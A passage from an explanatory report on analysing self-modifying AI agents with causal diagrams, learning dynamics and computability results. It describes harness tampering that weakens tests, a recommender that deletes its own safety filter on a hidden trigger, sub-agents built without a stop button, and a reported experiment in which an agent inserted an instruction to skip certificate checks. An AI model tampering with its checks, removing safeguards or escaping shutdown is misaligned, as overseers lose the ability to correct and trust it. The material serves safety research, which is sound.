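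Quantities are harder to determine from a graph. In the earlier example of partisan posts, the daily number kept rising when g, the strength of the feedback, was 1. With g at 0.99, the first three days bring 1, 1.99 and 2.97 posts, nearly the same as with g at 1, but the number never exceeds 100. Both cases have the same graph, so telling them apart requires reasoning about the update rule itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues also needed an induction over steps to prove that a self-modifying agent keeps choosing well by its original utility function.

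### Changes that redraw the graph

Self-modification can break the assumption that the template stays the same, because a recommender that edits its own code can add or redirect arrows. For example, if it starts using the reader's location in its second week, the third week has a variable that wasn't in the first.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a self-modifying agent as a learner with a family of hypotheses, an update rule and a layer that decides which self-edits to accept. An edit can replace the family of hypotheses, so a diagram based on the original family may lack nodes for what a later one represents. The missing nodes can matter in practice. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that edit their harness, the software that connects an AI model to its tools and tests. Later iterations inherit those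 edits, so damage to the system's integrity can accumulate. An unrolled graph can show a weakened test persisting from step to step, but only if the modeller gave that test a node.

Holtman notes that an agent can still build a more powerful sub-agent even if its own program is protected, and that the sub-agent would probably lack the stop button. He calls stopping such sub-agents in an emergency an unsolved problem.

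The usual reply is to make the agent's whole program the value of a single variable. A program is a string of symbols, so a new data source or reward calculation only changes that variable's value, and the graph stays the same. Similarly, an agent in the model of Everitt, Filan and colleagues can choose its next policy by naming a computer program. One small template can therefore represent any rewrite the agent could make.

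The difficulty appears when we apply the incentive tests. Let Z_t be the program, W_t the rest of the world, A_t the action and R_t the reward. The program contains the decision rule and the reward calculation, so it has arrows to A_t and R_t. The world also affects the reward. The action can change both the next program, Z_{t+1}, and the next state of the world, W_{t+1}. There is also an arrow from Z_t to W_{t+1}, because the program runs on a physical computer that uses power and that people can inspect.

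Every program, state of the world and action that comes after the first action lies on a path from that action to some reward. For example, A_1 → Z_2 → R_2 passes through the program, and A_1 → W_2 → R_2 passes through the world. The test for a control incentive is positive for all of them, so the graph can no longer be used to rule out such an incentive for any of them.

Scoring the future by today's reward function does not help here. It removes the arrow from Z_2 to the reward, and planning as if the decision rule will never change removes the arrow from Z_2 to A_2. But the path A_1 → Z_2 → W_3 remains, and today's reward function scores W_3. The privacy condition excluded this kind of path, but it fails once the reward function is part of a node that affects the world.

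A modeller can split the program into parts again, with separate nodes for the reward calculation, the memory and, say, a filter that caps partisan posts. Each missing arrow is then a factual claim about the system. For example, there may be no arrow from the recommender's actions to the filter because the filter runs on a machine that the recommender cannot write to. To cover self-modification, the modeller can list every change the program can make and include every arrow that any of those changes could create. If this combined template has no path from posts through opinions to the reward, no sequence of the listed changes can create one, because each week's actual graph contains only arrows from the template.

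Each additional thing the program is allowed to change may add arrows to the graph, and if the program can rewrite everything, the graph has nearly every possible arrow. A graph can therefore rule out only what the limits on self-modification already prevent. It is still useful for working out what several limits achieve together, since a path through five variables is easy to miss in a list of permissions.

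Unrolling is best suited to design questions about systems when someone can list their possible links. The publisher can use it to check whether a three-week reward lets the recommender gain through its own retraining, and whether changing the reward would close that route. It doesn't show whether the trained program will find the route, or whether readers' opinions will eventually level off. If the recommender can also rewrite the code that computes its reward, the publisher has to restrict that access before using a diagram to rule out tampering.

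## The case for putting the learning process in the model

An unrolled diagram can show that this week's posts affect next month's recommender. But its arrows don't show how strongly each version shapes the next, so they can't show whether readers' opinions will level off or keep moving. Supporters of a third view therefore include the update rule in the model. They argue that this rule determines where a changing system ends up, and some add that it is what makes the system an agent.

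### Demski's dynamic view

Abram Demski made the general argument in his exchange with Wentworth, who pictured an agent as a finite piece of machinery that takes in information and makes one decision. Demski suggested picturing it as something more like a flow through a fluid.

One of Demski's complaints about static decision theory is that it leaves out how an agent came to face a problem. His example is the smoking lesion, a puzzle in which a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The question is whether someone who knows this should smoke. Demski rejects the standard version because it doesn't explain how the agent got into that position. If the agent chooses by careful reasoning, for instance, it is unclear how the lesion could influence the choice. Similarly, a static analysis of the recommender might take an agitated reader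 as given and evaluate which posts suit that reader, even though an earlier version of the recommender made the reader agitated.

Demski also objects to how static theory divides an agent into a part that forms beliefs and a decision theory that picks the best action given those beliefs. This division leaves out learning how to act. An agent with limited computing power cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it may understand its situation and still not have learned to respond well. Demski therefore judges such an agent by how it updates, not by any single decision. One can only expect it to move in the right direction over time, "if nothing kills us".

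His favourite example is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. At any moment these probabilities may violate the laws of probability, but they come closer to obeying them as the method runs.

Demski thinks that studying only equilibria, the states in which a process can rest, also misses a lot. Biologists can identify where evolution might stop by looking for populations that no rare mutant could take over. This doesn't show which resting place a population is likely to reach, because that depends on the basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to each one. It also misses orbits, in which a process keeps circling without ever resting.

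These complaints matter most for agents that create successors. Demski treats robust delegation, the problem of getting a successor or helper to do what one wants, as central to the theory of agency. He thinks existential risk comes more from failures of delegation than from failures of decision theory.

### The reply to Wentworth

Demski replied that Wentworth's example of the cat, whose goals people recognised long before they knew about evolution, overstates the case, because cats don't get everything right on the first try. Wentworth's own analysis of a single-celled organism had compared it to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small corrections, rather than to an expected-utility maximiser. Demski added that a theory of learning can still describe an agent at one moment, so researchers can adopt it without giving up snapshots. And because they had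 spent much more effort on static theory, he expected the easier discoveries to be in the theory of learning.

Demski also doubted that one-shot agents exist without a learning process behind them. He thought a lookup table that behaves like an agent would be very surprising unless a real agent had produced it, and that the same holds for anything in the universe with an agent-like design. The exceptions he could think of were Boltzmann brains, hypothetical minds that form from random matter by chance.

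Demski conceded that static questions are often easier to explore first, and he did not think Wentworth was making a mistake in his own research. He also accepted that a theory which requires learning would miss an agent that does something intelligent once, in isolation. His most important concession was that theories of long-run learning tend to avoid finite problems. At times he had called learning the easy version of the problem and one-shot rationality the hard version to leave for later.

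That last concession weakens the argument as a safety claim. A proof that the recommender improves in the long run does not assure the publisher that next Monday's version is safe, and that version may do the damage. Demski said that researchers would like guarantees against catastrophic mistakes. His argument gives good reasons to model the learning process, but such a model helps the publisher only if it also covers the intermediate steps.

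### Nodes for the rules

Researchers on causal models have developed a way to draw a particular system, which Demski did not offer, and they begin from a similar observation. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* that theorists usually present a game as something to solve and leave how the players reach a solution out of the model. Hammond and colleagues include this process by giving each variable an extra parent, a mechanism node, which represents the rule that produces the variable. The mechanism is the agent's policy if the variable is a decision, and otherwise the set of probabilities that link the variable to its ordinary parents.

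In the recommender's diagram, one node stands for the reader's influenced opinions, and its mechanism stands for how posts change opinions. An arrow from that mechanism to the recommender's policy means that training would have produced a different policy if readers reacted to posts differently. An arrow from the opinions to the posts would instead mean that the recommender can see a reader's opinions before it chooses posts.

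The model also needs an assumption about how agents choose their policies. Hammond and colleagues write this as a "rationality relation", which lists the policies an agent might choose for each setting of the other mechanisms. Under the most common assumption, the agent may choose any policy that maximises its expected utility, given the other agents' policies. The relation can list several policies because some may be equally good. It can also describe agents that choose a policy that is only close to the best.

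Graphs over mechanism nodes may contain cycles. Suppose a rival publisher runs its own recommender for the same readers. The best policy for each recommender depends on the other's policy, so arrows run both ways between the two policy nodes. The ordinary variables still form an acyclic graph, because posts come before clicks. The loop summarises many rounds in which the recommenders adjust to each other.

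A solution is a combination of policies that satisfies every agent's rationality relation. If each agent makes one decision and responds as well as possible to the others, the solutions are the game's Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. A game may have several solutions or none, so Hammond and colleagues answer a question about it with a set of values, one for each solution. An analyst can then ask whether a claim holds in every solution or only in some.

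These loops conflict with a common assumption in causal research, that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. *Discovering Agents* illustrates the assumption with altitude and air temperature. The physical law relating the two is the same in every country, whatever its altitude. Learned policies are different because training fits them to their surroundings. If readers start to react differently, the recommender also changes once the publisher retrains it.

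### Interventions with and without time to adapt

Mechanism nodes distinguish two experiments that an ordinary causal graph treats as one. In the earlier one-step example, the trained recommender shows polarising posts because they agitate a moderate reader, who then clicks on 60 per cent of them. Suppose the publisher adds a label that stops these posts from agitating anyone. If the recommender stays as it is, it keeps showing polarising posts and the click rate falls to 30 per cent, the rate for a calm reader. If the publisher retrains the recommender with the labels in place, it switches to varied posts and the click rate is 40 per cent.

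Hammond and colleagues call an intervention post-policy if it comes too late for the agent to adapt, and pre-policy if the agent can take it into account. A post-policy intervention acts on an ordinary variable, which has no arrow leading back to a policy. A pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism node, so its effects can reach the policies too.

In one example, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated system decides whether to hire them. The system observes the worker's education but not their temperament. In one kind of equilibrium, no worker goes to university and the system hires everyone who applies without a degree. Since no graduates apply, the system could treat them in any way without doing worse. If someone then forces the worker to go to university and the system cannot adapt, the worker's expected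 wellbeing can drop from 5 to −1.5, because the system may reject graduates. In another kind of equilibrium, every worker goes to university and the system hires them all, so forcing the worker to go leaves expected wellbeing at 3.5.

In a different experiment, a lottery sends half of all workers to university, and the firm knows this before it sets up its hiring system. The firm can therefore no longer infer a worker's temperament from a degree. Its best hiring rule is to offer everyone a job, and the worker's expected wellbeing is 4.25. No equilibrium of the original game contains such a lottery, so an analyst could not find this result by searching those equilibria and would have to solve the changed game.

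*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to cases in between, where each agent responds only to the interventions it can see. If the publisher labels its posts and retrains its own recommender, the rival's recommender may run for weeks on a policy suited to unlabelled posts. The paper proves that any valid causal intervention in such a game breaks down into a set of simple ones.

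### Agents as systems that would adapt

The static method assumes we already know which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. *Discovering Agents* gives a way to find out by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe also produces an optimal result, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

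The paper's main illustration is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the squares are icy, and it slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the mouse the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30 per cent of the time. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it should start going left. It should also learn to go left if the ice instead becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slips the other way. The mouse's policy therefore depends on both the probability of where the cheese is and the probability of slipping, so the graph has an arrow from each of these mechanisms to the policy.

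A further test distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, then changes the ice again. The mouse no longer has a reason to respond, so its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese. To find all such arrows, the experimenter varies one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the policy changes.

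*Discovering Agents* proves that this procedure recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five demanding assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change, break ties the same way each time, and have a chance to learn about each intervention. The experimenter must also be able to replace any variable's rule with any deterministic function. This is possible in a software simulation, but a publisher can't rewrite how its readers form opinions. The procedure fails in some cases that the assumptions exclude. For example, when a person and a robot share one goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

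The definition has a surprising consequence for trained systems. A thermostat keeps its settings if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers may be one, since they would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns generally does not count as an agent, while the process that trained it does. A released version of the recommender would show the same posts for the rest of the week even if readers stopped reacting to them. With the Sunday retraining included, the system would change, so the recommender and its training process together are an agent in this sense. (A program whose training has ended could still qualify if it adapted within a single run, as a language model can when its prompt describes a change.)

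This conclusion supports the process-level view because it means that a goal is pursued partly outside any single version of the agent. It also explains why, as described earlier, the predicted-click reward fails if the publisher trains the click predictor on ordinary user data. In the graph with mechanism nodes, such training creates a path from how readers react to posts, through how the system predicts clicks, to the recommender's policy. The system is then influencing readers in a goal-directed way, by the definition in *Discovering Agents*.

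A different mistake can arise in actor-critic learning, a common design in which a "critic" predicts the reward of each action and an "actor" follows the critic's recommendations. Because the actor only follows recommendations, a modeler might reasonably treat it as a simple mechanism and draw the critic as the sole agent. The static test then finds no incentive to control the state of the world or the reward, although the whole system acts to influence both. The paper credits this objection to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The experimental procedure finds two agents here, an actor that aims for a high rating from the critic and a critic that aims for accurate ratings. Drawing the actor and critic as one agent also reveals the missing incentive.

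The results still depend on which variables the analyst includes. If the model leaves out the agent's actual goal, the procedure labels the direct causes of that goal as the agent's goals instead. An analyst who omitted clicks could conclude that agitating readers is itself the recommender's goal. *Discovering Agents* acknowledges this and describes each choice of variables as a frame for viewing the system.

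### Drawing the learning itself

In both frameworks, a policy node stands for whatever policy the agent has arrived at. Arrows can lead to it from other mechanisms but not from ordinary variables, such as an action or a reward, so neither framework can represent the agent learning from what happened.

Ånestrand removes this restriction by adding arrows from ordinary variables to mechanisms, which he calls update edges. In his bandit example, described earlier, update edges run from each action and its reward to the next policy, while the rule that generates the rewards stays the same. He adds these edges to dynamic Bayesian networks, the repeating templates used for unrolled diagrams.

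He allows an update edge only if the variable directly affects the mechanism at every later step. The recommender's clicks qualify if retraining carries their effect forward from version to version. A click that the program uses only to choose the next post and then discards doesn't qualify, since ordinary arrows can represent its effect.

Ånestrand moves from this picture to one with goals by introducing a temporally abstracted model, which describes the system once learning has converged. For the bandit, this is the earlier diagram with a single decision. The arrow from the reward rule to the policy means that the agent would have settled on a different option if that option had given the most reward. The model uses relations similar to those of Hammond and colleagues to specify the combinations of policy and surroundings in which the system can remain. Ånestrand compares the move to the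 philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between describing a system physically and describing it in terms of its beliefs and desires.

The shorter model leaves out how likely each outcome is. In one of his examples, Ånestrand sets aside the low probability that the agent settles on a suboptimal policy. A two-option bandit shows how much this can matter. One option pays 30 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the agent starts by choosing each half the time. Under the update rule from Ånestrand's example, the agent raises its probability of choosing an option by 5 percentage points when that option pays and lowers it by 5 points when it doesn't. Learning stops when one probability reaches 100 per cent. By direct calculation, the agent ends up always choosing the worse option in about 2.4 per cent of runs. If the options pay 40 and 10 per cent of the time, this happens in about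 2 runs in 100,000.

The starting point matters even more. If the agent begins with a 5 per cent chance of picking the better option, and the options again have reward rates of 30 and 20 per cent, it settles on the worse one in about a third of runs. In a static model, the arrow from the reward rule to the policy is the same in all these cases. To know how often retraining will produce a bad recommender, a publisher has to look at the update rule and the starting version.

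Learning can also stop before the agent has learned everything. In Ånestrand's longer example, an agent learns a response to each value of a signal, 0 or 1, and its responses affect the next signal. For some settings, once the agent has settled its response to one value, the signal stays at that value and the agent never learns how to respond to the other. Which value remains depends on which response the agent settles first. Similarly, a recommender could drive away its moderate readers and then have no data on what they like. It would look stable, but that wouldn't show how it would treat a moderate reader who came back.

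### Same fixed point, opposite behaviour

A fixed point is a state that the update rule maps to itself. Two processes can share one and still behave in opposite ways around it. Let x be the number of partisan posts a reader sees each day this week, and x′ next week's number. Suppose one recommender follows

x′ = 1 + 0.5x

and another follows

x′ = −1 + 1.5x.

Setting x′ equal to x shows that both have their only fixed point at 2. If something pushes the number up to 2.1, the recommender with the factor 0.5 halves the distance from 2 each week, going to 2.05, 2.025 and 2.0125. The one with the factor 1.5 increases the distance by half each week, going to 2.15, 2.225 and 2.3375, and is near 7.8 after ten weeks. For any rule of the form x′ = a + bx, the fixed point is stable, meaning that nearby states return to it, exactly when b is strictly between −1 and 1.

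This difference determines whether a process claim is true. Suppose the publisher counts a week as safe if readers see at most three partisan posts a day. With the factor 0.5, a week at three or fewer posts a day is followed by one at 2.5 or fewer, so safety is an invariant. With the factor 1.5, it is not, because a safe week at 2.9 is followed by an unsafe one at 3.35. Both recommenders have the same safe equilibrium, so an analysis of the equilibrium alone could not distinguish them.

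The same rules can illustrate what Demski meant by basins and orbits. Suppose the recommender with the factor 1.5 can't show fewer than 0 or more than 10 partisan posts. It has three fixed points, 0, 2 and 10. The number of partisan posts falls to 0 from any start below 2 and rises to 10 from any start above 2. A list of equilibria would include 2, where the process almost never ends up, but wouldn't show that a small difference at the start can decide whether it ends at 0 or 10. An orbit appears if x′ = 4 − x. The fixed point is again 2, but a start at 2.1 makes the number alternate between 2.1 and 1.9 forever.

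### Loops as equations

*Discovering Agents* models loops between mechanisms using the theory of cyclic causal models, which Bongers, Peters and colleagues developed. The equations of such a model may have one solution, several or none, but a process may not settle at a solution even when there is only one. For example, x = 1 + 0.5x and x = −1 + 1.5x both have the single solution x = 2. Repeatedly updating x with the first equation moves it towards 2, while updating it with the second moves it further away unless it starts there. Checking that a unique solution exists is therefore not enough to tell whether the process will reach it.

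*Discovering Agents* reports that the economists Halbert White and Karim Chalak also objected that if a model has several solutions or none, it is unclear what value a variable would have taken under an intervention. They proposed "settable systems", which distinguish the value a variable takes in response to others from a value that someone sets. According to Hammond and colleagues, a settable system specifies both the algorithm agents use to choose and the procedure that selects one equilibrium among many. Their own causal games leave both out and give an answer for each equilibrium.

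Static and process-level models suit different safety claims. If the publisher can show that the recommenders don't agitate readers in any equilibrium, it doesn't need to know which equilibrium they will reach, though it does need to know that they will reach one. If only some equilibria are safe, the publisher needs to know the learning algorithm and the starting point to work out which one the recommenders will reach.

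### Settling first or intervening first

Denver Dash, who studied causal models of systems in equilibrium, showed that the result of intervening on a system can depend on whether the intervention comes before or after the system is allowed to settle. Suppose, for example, that each week 100 people sign up for a newsletter and 10 per cent of its readers leave. The list settles at 1,000 readers, because 100 then leave each week. In this settled state, the number of people leaving equals the number signing up, and the number of readers is ten times the number leaving. Read as a causal model, these two equations form a chain from sign-ups to departures to readers.

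Now the publisher holds the list at 500 and puts any extra sign-ups on a waiting list. The number of readers comes last in the chain, so setting it changes nothing else, and the model predicts that 100 people will still leave each week. In reality, 10 per cent of the 500 readers leave, or 50 a week. The prediction fails because the equation for departures came from a balance that the intervention destroyed. The chain still predicts the effects of other interventions correctly. If sign-ups double, for example, it predicts 200 departures a week and 2,000 readers.

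Hammond and colleagues distinguish post-policy interventions, where the analyst computes the outcomes of the original game and then changes them, from pre-policy interventions, where the analyst changes the game and then computes its outcomes. Pre-policy interventions are the right choice for a recommender that the publisher will retrain, but they assume that the changed system settles again. If a fixed point is unstable, a small intervention can push the system away from it, and the system may never return to any equilibrium the analyst computed.

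Ånestrand runs into a related problem. In his signal example, a signal of 1 gives the agent an even chance of receiving the same payoff as on the previous step. With one choice of settings, the agent gets a payoff of 1 in 73 per cent of the steps where the signal is 1 without intervention, but in 68 per cent if someone sets the signal to 1 from outside. The figures differ because a signal that is 1 without intervention was probably also 1 on the previous step, when payoffs ran higher, while setting the signal gives no information about the past. A model of the system at equilibrium leaves out previous steps, so Ånestrand has to represent their effect with a hidden variable that influences both the signal and the payoff.

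The publisher can avoid these errors by keeping the update rule in the model, but it has to know the rule. It cannot estimate the factor b from a recommender that always sits at its fixed point, because a process at rest looks the same whatever b is. Someone has to disturb the system, or watch it after an accidental disturbance, and measure whether it returns. The estimate also goes out of date if the learning rule changes. Suppose an automatic tuner, or the recommender itself, replaces the rule x′ = 1 + 0.5x with x′ = −1 + 1.5x while readers are seeing two partisan posts a day. They would continue to see two a day until something pushed the number away from 2.

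## The case that no check in advance can cover every successor

Supporters of the fourth view conclude that no check made before a system starts changing itself can cover every successor it might produce. They rely on theorems from the 1930s to the 1950s about what one program can establish about another. Even a publisher who knows the recommender's code and update rule exactly might be unable to tell whether every later version will be safe.

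### Rice's theorem and a hidden trigger

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Henry Gordon Rice later extended this result to other properties of behaviour, meaning which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Rice's theorem says that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which are often easy to check.

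*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to harm. Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program will harm people. We could then write a program that first runs a computation C, which cannot hurt anyone by itself, and then runs a routine that harms people. The program is harmful exactly if C halts, so we could use the checker to find out whether C halts. Since C can be any computation, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

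The same construction works for a recommender that modifies itself. Suppose it needs the filter from the earlier example to stay within the 30 per cent limit on partisan posts. Every Sunday the recommender runs one more step of C, and if C has halted, it deletes the filter. The recommender stays safe forever exactly if C never halts. The publisher can check next Sunday's change by running C up to that step, but no method can determine for every C whether the recommender will stay safe on all future Sundays. If C searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, the publisher would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742. If the publisher waits instead, it will learn that C halts only when the filter is gone, and if C never halts, no number of safe weeks will prove that.

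### Preserving safety as one more property

In this example, each update is easy to check. In the single-author preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that even one update can be undecidable. The paper represents self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns any program into its successor, and it assumes that programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour. Whether a program keeps its safety status under Φ then depends only on the program's behaviour.

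Rice's theorem applies if some programs keep their status and others don't. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor, so that program's status changes. He also assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor, so its status stays the same. So no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ preserves its status. This step applies the theorem correctly.

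He then draws two stronger conclusions. The first is that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if we know the current one is. The second is that we can certify that a system will stay safe only once its behaviour has stopped changing, which in his terms makes it narrow and no longer general.

Neither conclusion follows from the theorem, because the theorem also covers programs whose current safety is unknown, and that uncertainty can be the only source of the difficulty. In the preprint's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the update stops it from giving an output for any input except 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the update will make it unsafe.

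A different update rule, invented for this report, shows how much of the two conclusions is true. Suppose a recommender is safe if it answers every request with a post and never shows a banned post. Each update replaces every sports post with a banned post and every weather post with one about the next day's weather. Suppose also that the current recommender answers its nth request with a sports post if C has halted within n steps, and with a weather post otherwise. This recommender is safe whatever C does. Its successor is safe only if C never halts, so no algorithm can correctly decide for every C whether the successor is safe. The first conclusion therefore holds for some update rules.

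The second fails under the same rule. A recommender that shows only weather posts behaves differently after every update, yet it's easy to prove that all its successors are safe, because an update can only replace one weather post with another. So a system can keep changing and still have a certificate that covers all its successors.

### The Gödel machine

If some programs have such proofs, a designer could build a system that changes itself only when it has found one. The Gödel machine, mentioned earlier, is such a system, and Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, sets out how it works. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, its rewards, whatever is known about its environment, and the utility function it should maximise. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted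 proofs. It carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

expected utility of switching to the rewrite > expected utility of continuing the search.

The rewrite may even replace the proof searcher. The machine doesn't have to calculate either side exactly. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later. The machine therefore switches only if making the present rewrite is better than waiting for any of those. In this sense, Schmidhuber proves that each switch is globally optimal. He adds that a proof for a rewrite must already account for the further rewrites it will lead to, so a single proof covers all later levels of self-modification.

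Schmidhuber accepts that the machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove. He doubts that Rice's theorem matters much in practice, because the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs and a typical machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. This is a fair reply to the claim that such questions have no computable answer, but it doesn't show that the machine can find the answer in time, because a finite number of cases can still be too many to check.

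The optimality theorem also gives only a limited guarantee of safety, because it concerns expected utility as the axioms describe it. If an axiom wrongly states that posts have no effect on readers' opinions, a news recommender built this way could prove that a rewrite is beneficial even though the rewrite agitates readers. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot prove the condition its guarantee depends on.

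### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

This limit on self-knowledge becomes a practical problem when an agent must approve a successor that also acts on proofs. Researchers call an agent "tiling" if it builds agents of its own kind, which then build more. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent can trust a successor, in the relevant sense, if it can prove that whatever the successor concludes will be true.

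Löb's theorem, from 1955, limits this kind of trust. Let S be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and let □P mean "S proves P". Then

if S proves (□P → P), S also proves P.

So S can endorse its own proofs of a statement only where it can already prove the statement.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found that this blocks the most natural design. Their agent takes an action only after proving in S that the action serves its goal. Suppose it considers building a more capable successor that follows the same rule in the same S. The agent knows that the successor will act only on proofs. To approve the successor, it has to infer "this change is safe" from "the successor has proved that this change is safe", for changes it hasn't examined.

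In the recommender's case, one possible change is to delete the filter. General trust in S would include the statement "if S proves that deleting the filter is safe, then deleting the filter is safe". By Löb's theorem, S would then prove that deleting the filter is safe. Any reasonable S also proves that it isn't, so S would contradict itself. The agent must therefore do without general trust. This problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, means the agent can approve only successors whose actions it has already checked one by one. An agent that could do this would have little use for a more capable successor.

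It also restricts the Gödel machine, which can't assume that a successor's later rewrites will be good merely because the successor would have proved them good in the same system. The machine can still approve a rewrite on other grounds, for example that it speeds up the program and leaves all its decisions unchanged.

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let S₁ be S₀ plus the principle that whatever S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same principle about S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₂ can trust a successor that uses S₁, which can trust one that uses S₀, where the chain ends. This is unattractive for an agent that should keep improving indefinitely, since each generation can prove less than the one before. It may be enough for a recommender with a fixed lifespan. For example, a publisher that expects one rewrite a week for ten years could start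 its recommender at about S₅₂₀.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed systems in which the level is an unspecified number, so that every generation can use the same formal system. They regarded this as a technical workaround that only partly resolved the underlying puzzle. They left open what criterion an agent should use if it reasons with probabilities, as any real-world agent must.

The obstacle concerns what the agent can prove about itself, so it doesn't limit the publisher in the same way. A person who accepts S can verify that every permitted successor acts only on proofs in S, and conclude that the successors' actions are safe. The person has to assume that S is reliable, but mathematicians make the same kind of assumption whenever they rely on a proof.

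### Successors that nobody can simulate

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) names the wider problem after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked on how hard it is to write characters more intelligent than their author. An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as capable as the successor. An agent building a more capable successor therefore has to reason about it in general terms, much as someone can expect a strong chess program to win without predicting its moves. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual model of a rational agent as an expected-utility maximiser leaves out this kind of reasoning. They use formal proof as a stand-in for it, though they think real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs.

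An earlier paper, *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), showed that simple designs fail in one of two ways. Some run into the Löbian obstacle and can't justify even obviously safe rewrites. Others trust their successors too much. For example, an agent whose only goal is that someone should press a button at some point may reason that its successor will make sure of this, so it needn't press the button now. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. A solution therefore has to do more than restore trust, because an agent that accepts every successor's reasoning can fail at a trivial task.

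Other proposals replace certainty with probability. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to any finite degree of precision. Their proof shows that such an assignment exists but gives no way to compute it. Researchers have since proved that some idealised agents keep their goals through self-modification, but the proofs rest on assumptions that need separate examination.

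### Programs that come with proofs

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that accepts any program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Developers can give up one of these requirements. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues works only for arbitrary programs. Every checker fails on some program, but there needn't be one program on which they all fail.

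Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. The record holder among those with five internal states takes 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, nobody had yet proved that about 40 other five-state programs run forever, and they argued that checking a superintelligent machine would be harder still. In 2024 a group of volunteers, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state programs with a computer-checked proof. This shows that people can settle particular cases of a problem that is undecidable in general, but because the five-state case took decades, it gives little reason to expect similar success with large systems.

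A checker may also return "unknown". If the publisher rejects every update that gets this result, and the checker never labels an unsafe update safe, no unsafe update gets through, but the publisher also rejects some safe ones. Proof-carrying code applies this idea by requiring whoever proposes a program to supply a proof that it is safe, so the checker only has to verify the proof. Gumbau Mezquita objects that such a system can't carry out safe actions whose proofs are too complex. He also concedes that his theorem may not apply if designers limit self-modification to a small, fixed set of changes, though he thinks this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement.

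Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted classes of programs. In their view, a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs a programming language that can express any computation, and the state of the world as its input. But some programs in such a language can still be proved to behave as intended, including simple one-line programs. The whole system also doesn't need a proof, because a filter that the program can't alter or bypass gives the same guarantee whatever the program computes.

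This reply is stronger for simple properties than for the ones developers care about most. Developers can fairly easily specify that at most 30 per cent of posts may be partisan, but nobody has a comparable definition of "does not manipulate readers", and a proof about outputs doesn't show how readers will respond to them.

Developers of today's self-improving agents have mostly stopped trying to rule out every error. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove that no general method can decide whether a self-modification is an improvement. They report that working systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark scores. Such scores can be misleading even as a measure of improvement. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that a coding agent's benchmark score need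 not match its potential to produce better successors.

A change that passes a score-based check can also harm later versions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a second agent and its own method of improvement. Some benchmark tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had confirmed, and the editing agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The experimenters had planted the misleading tasks, so the result doesn't show how often this happens by accident. Requiring a proof that each update preserves certificate checks would have stopped the change, but only if someone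 had thought of that property beforehand.

### Architectures that always halt

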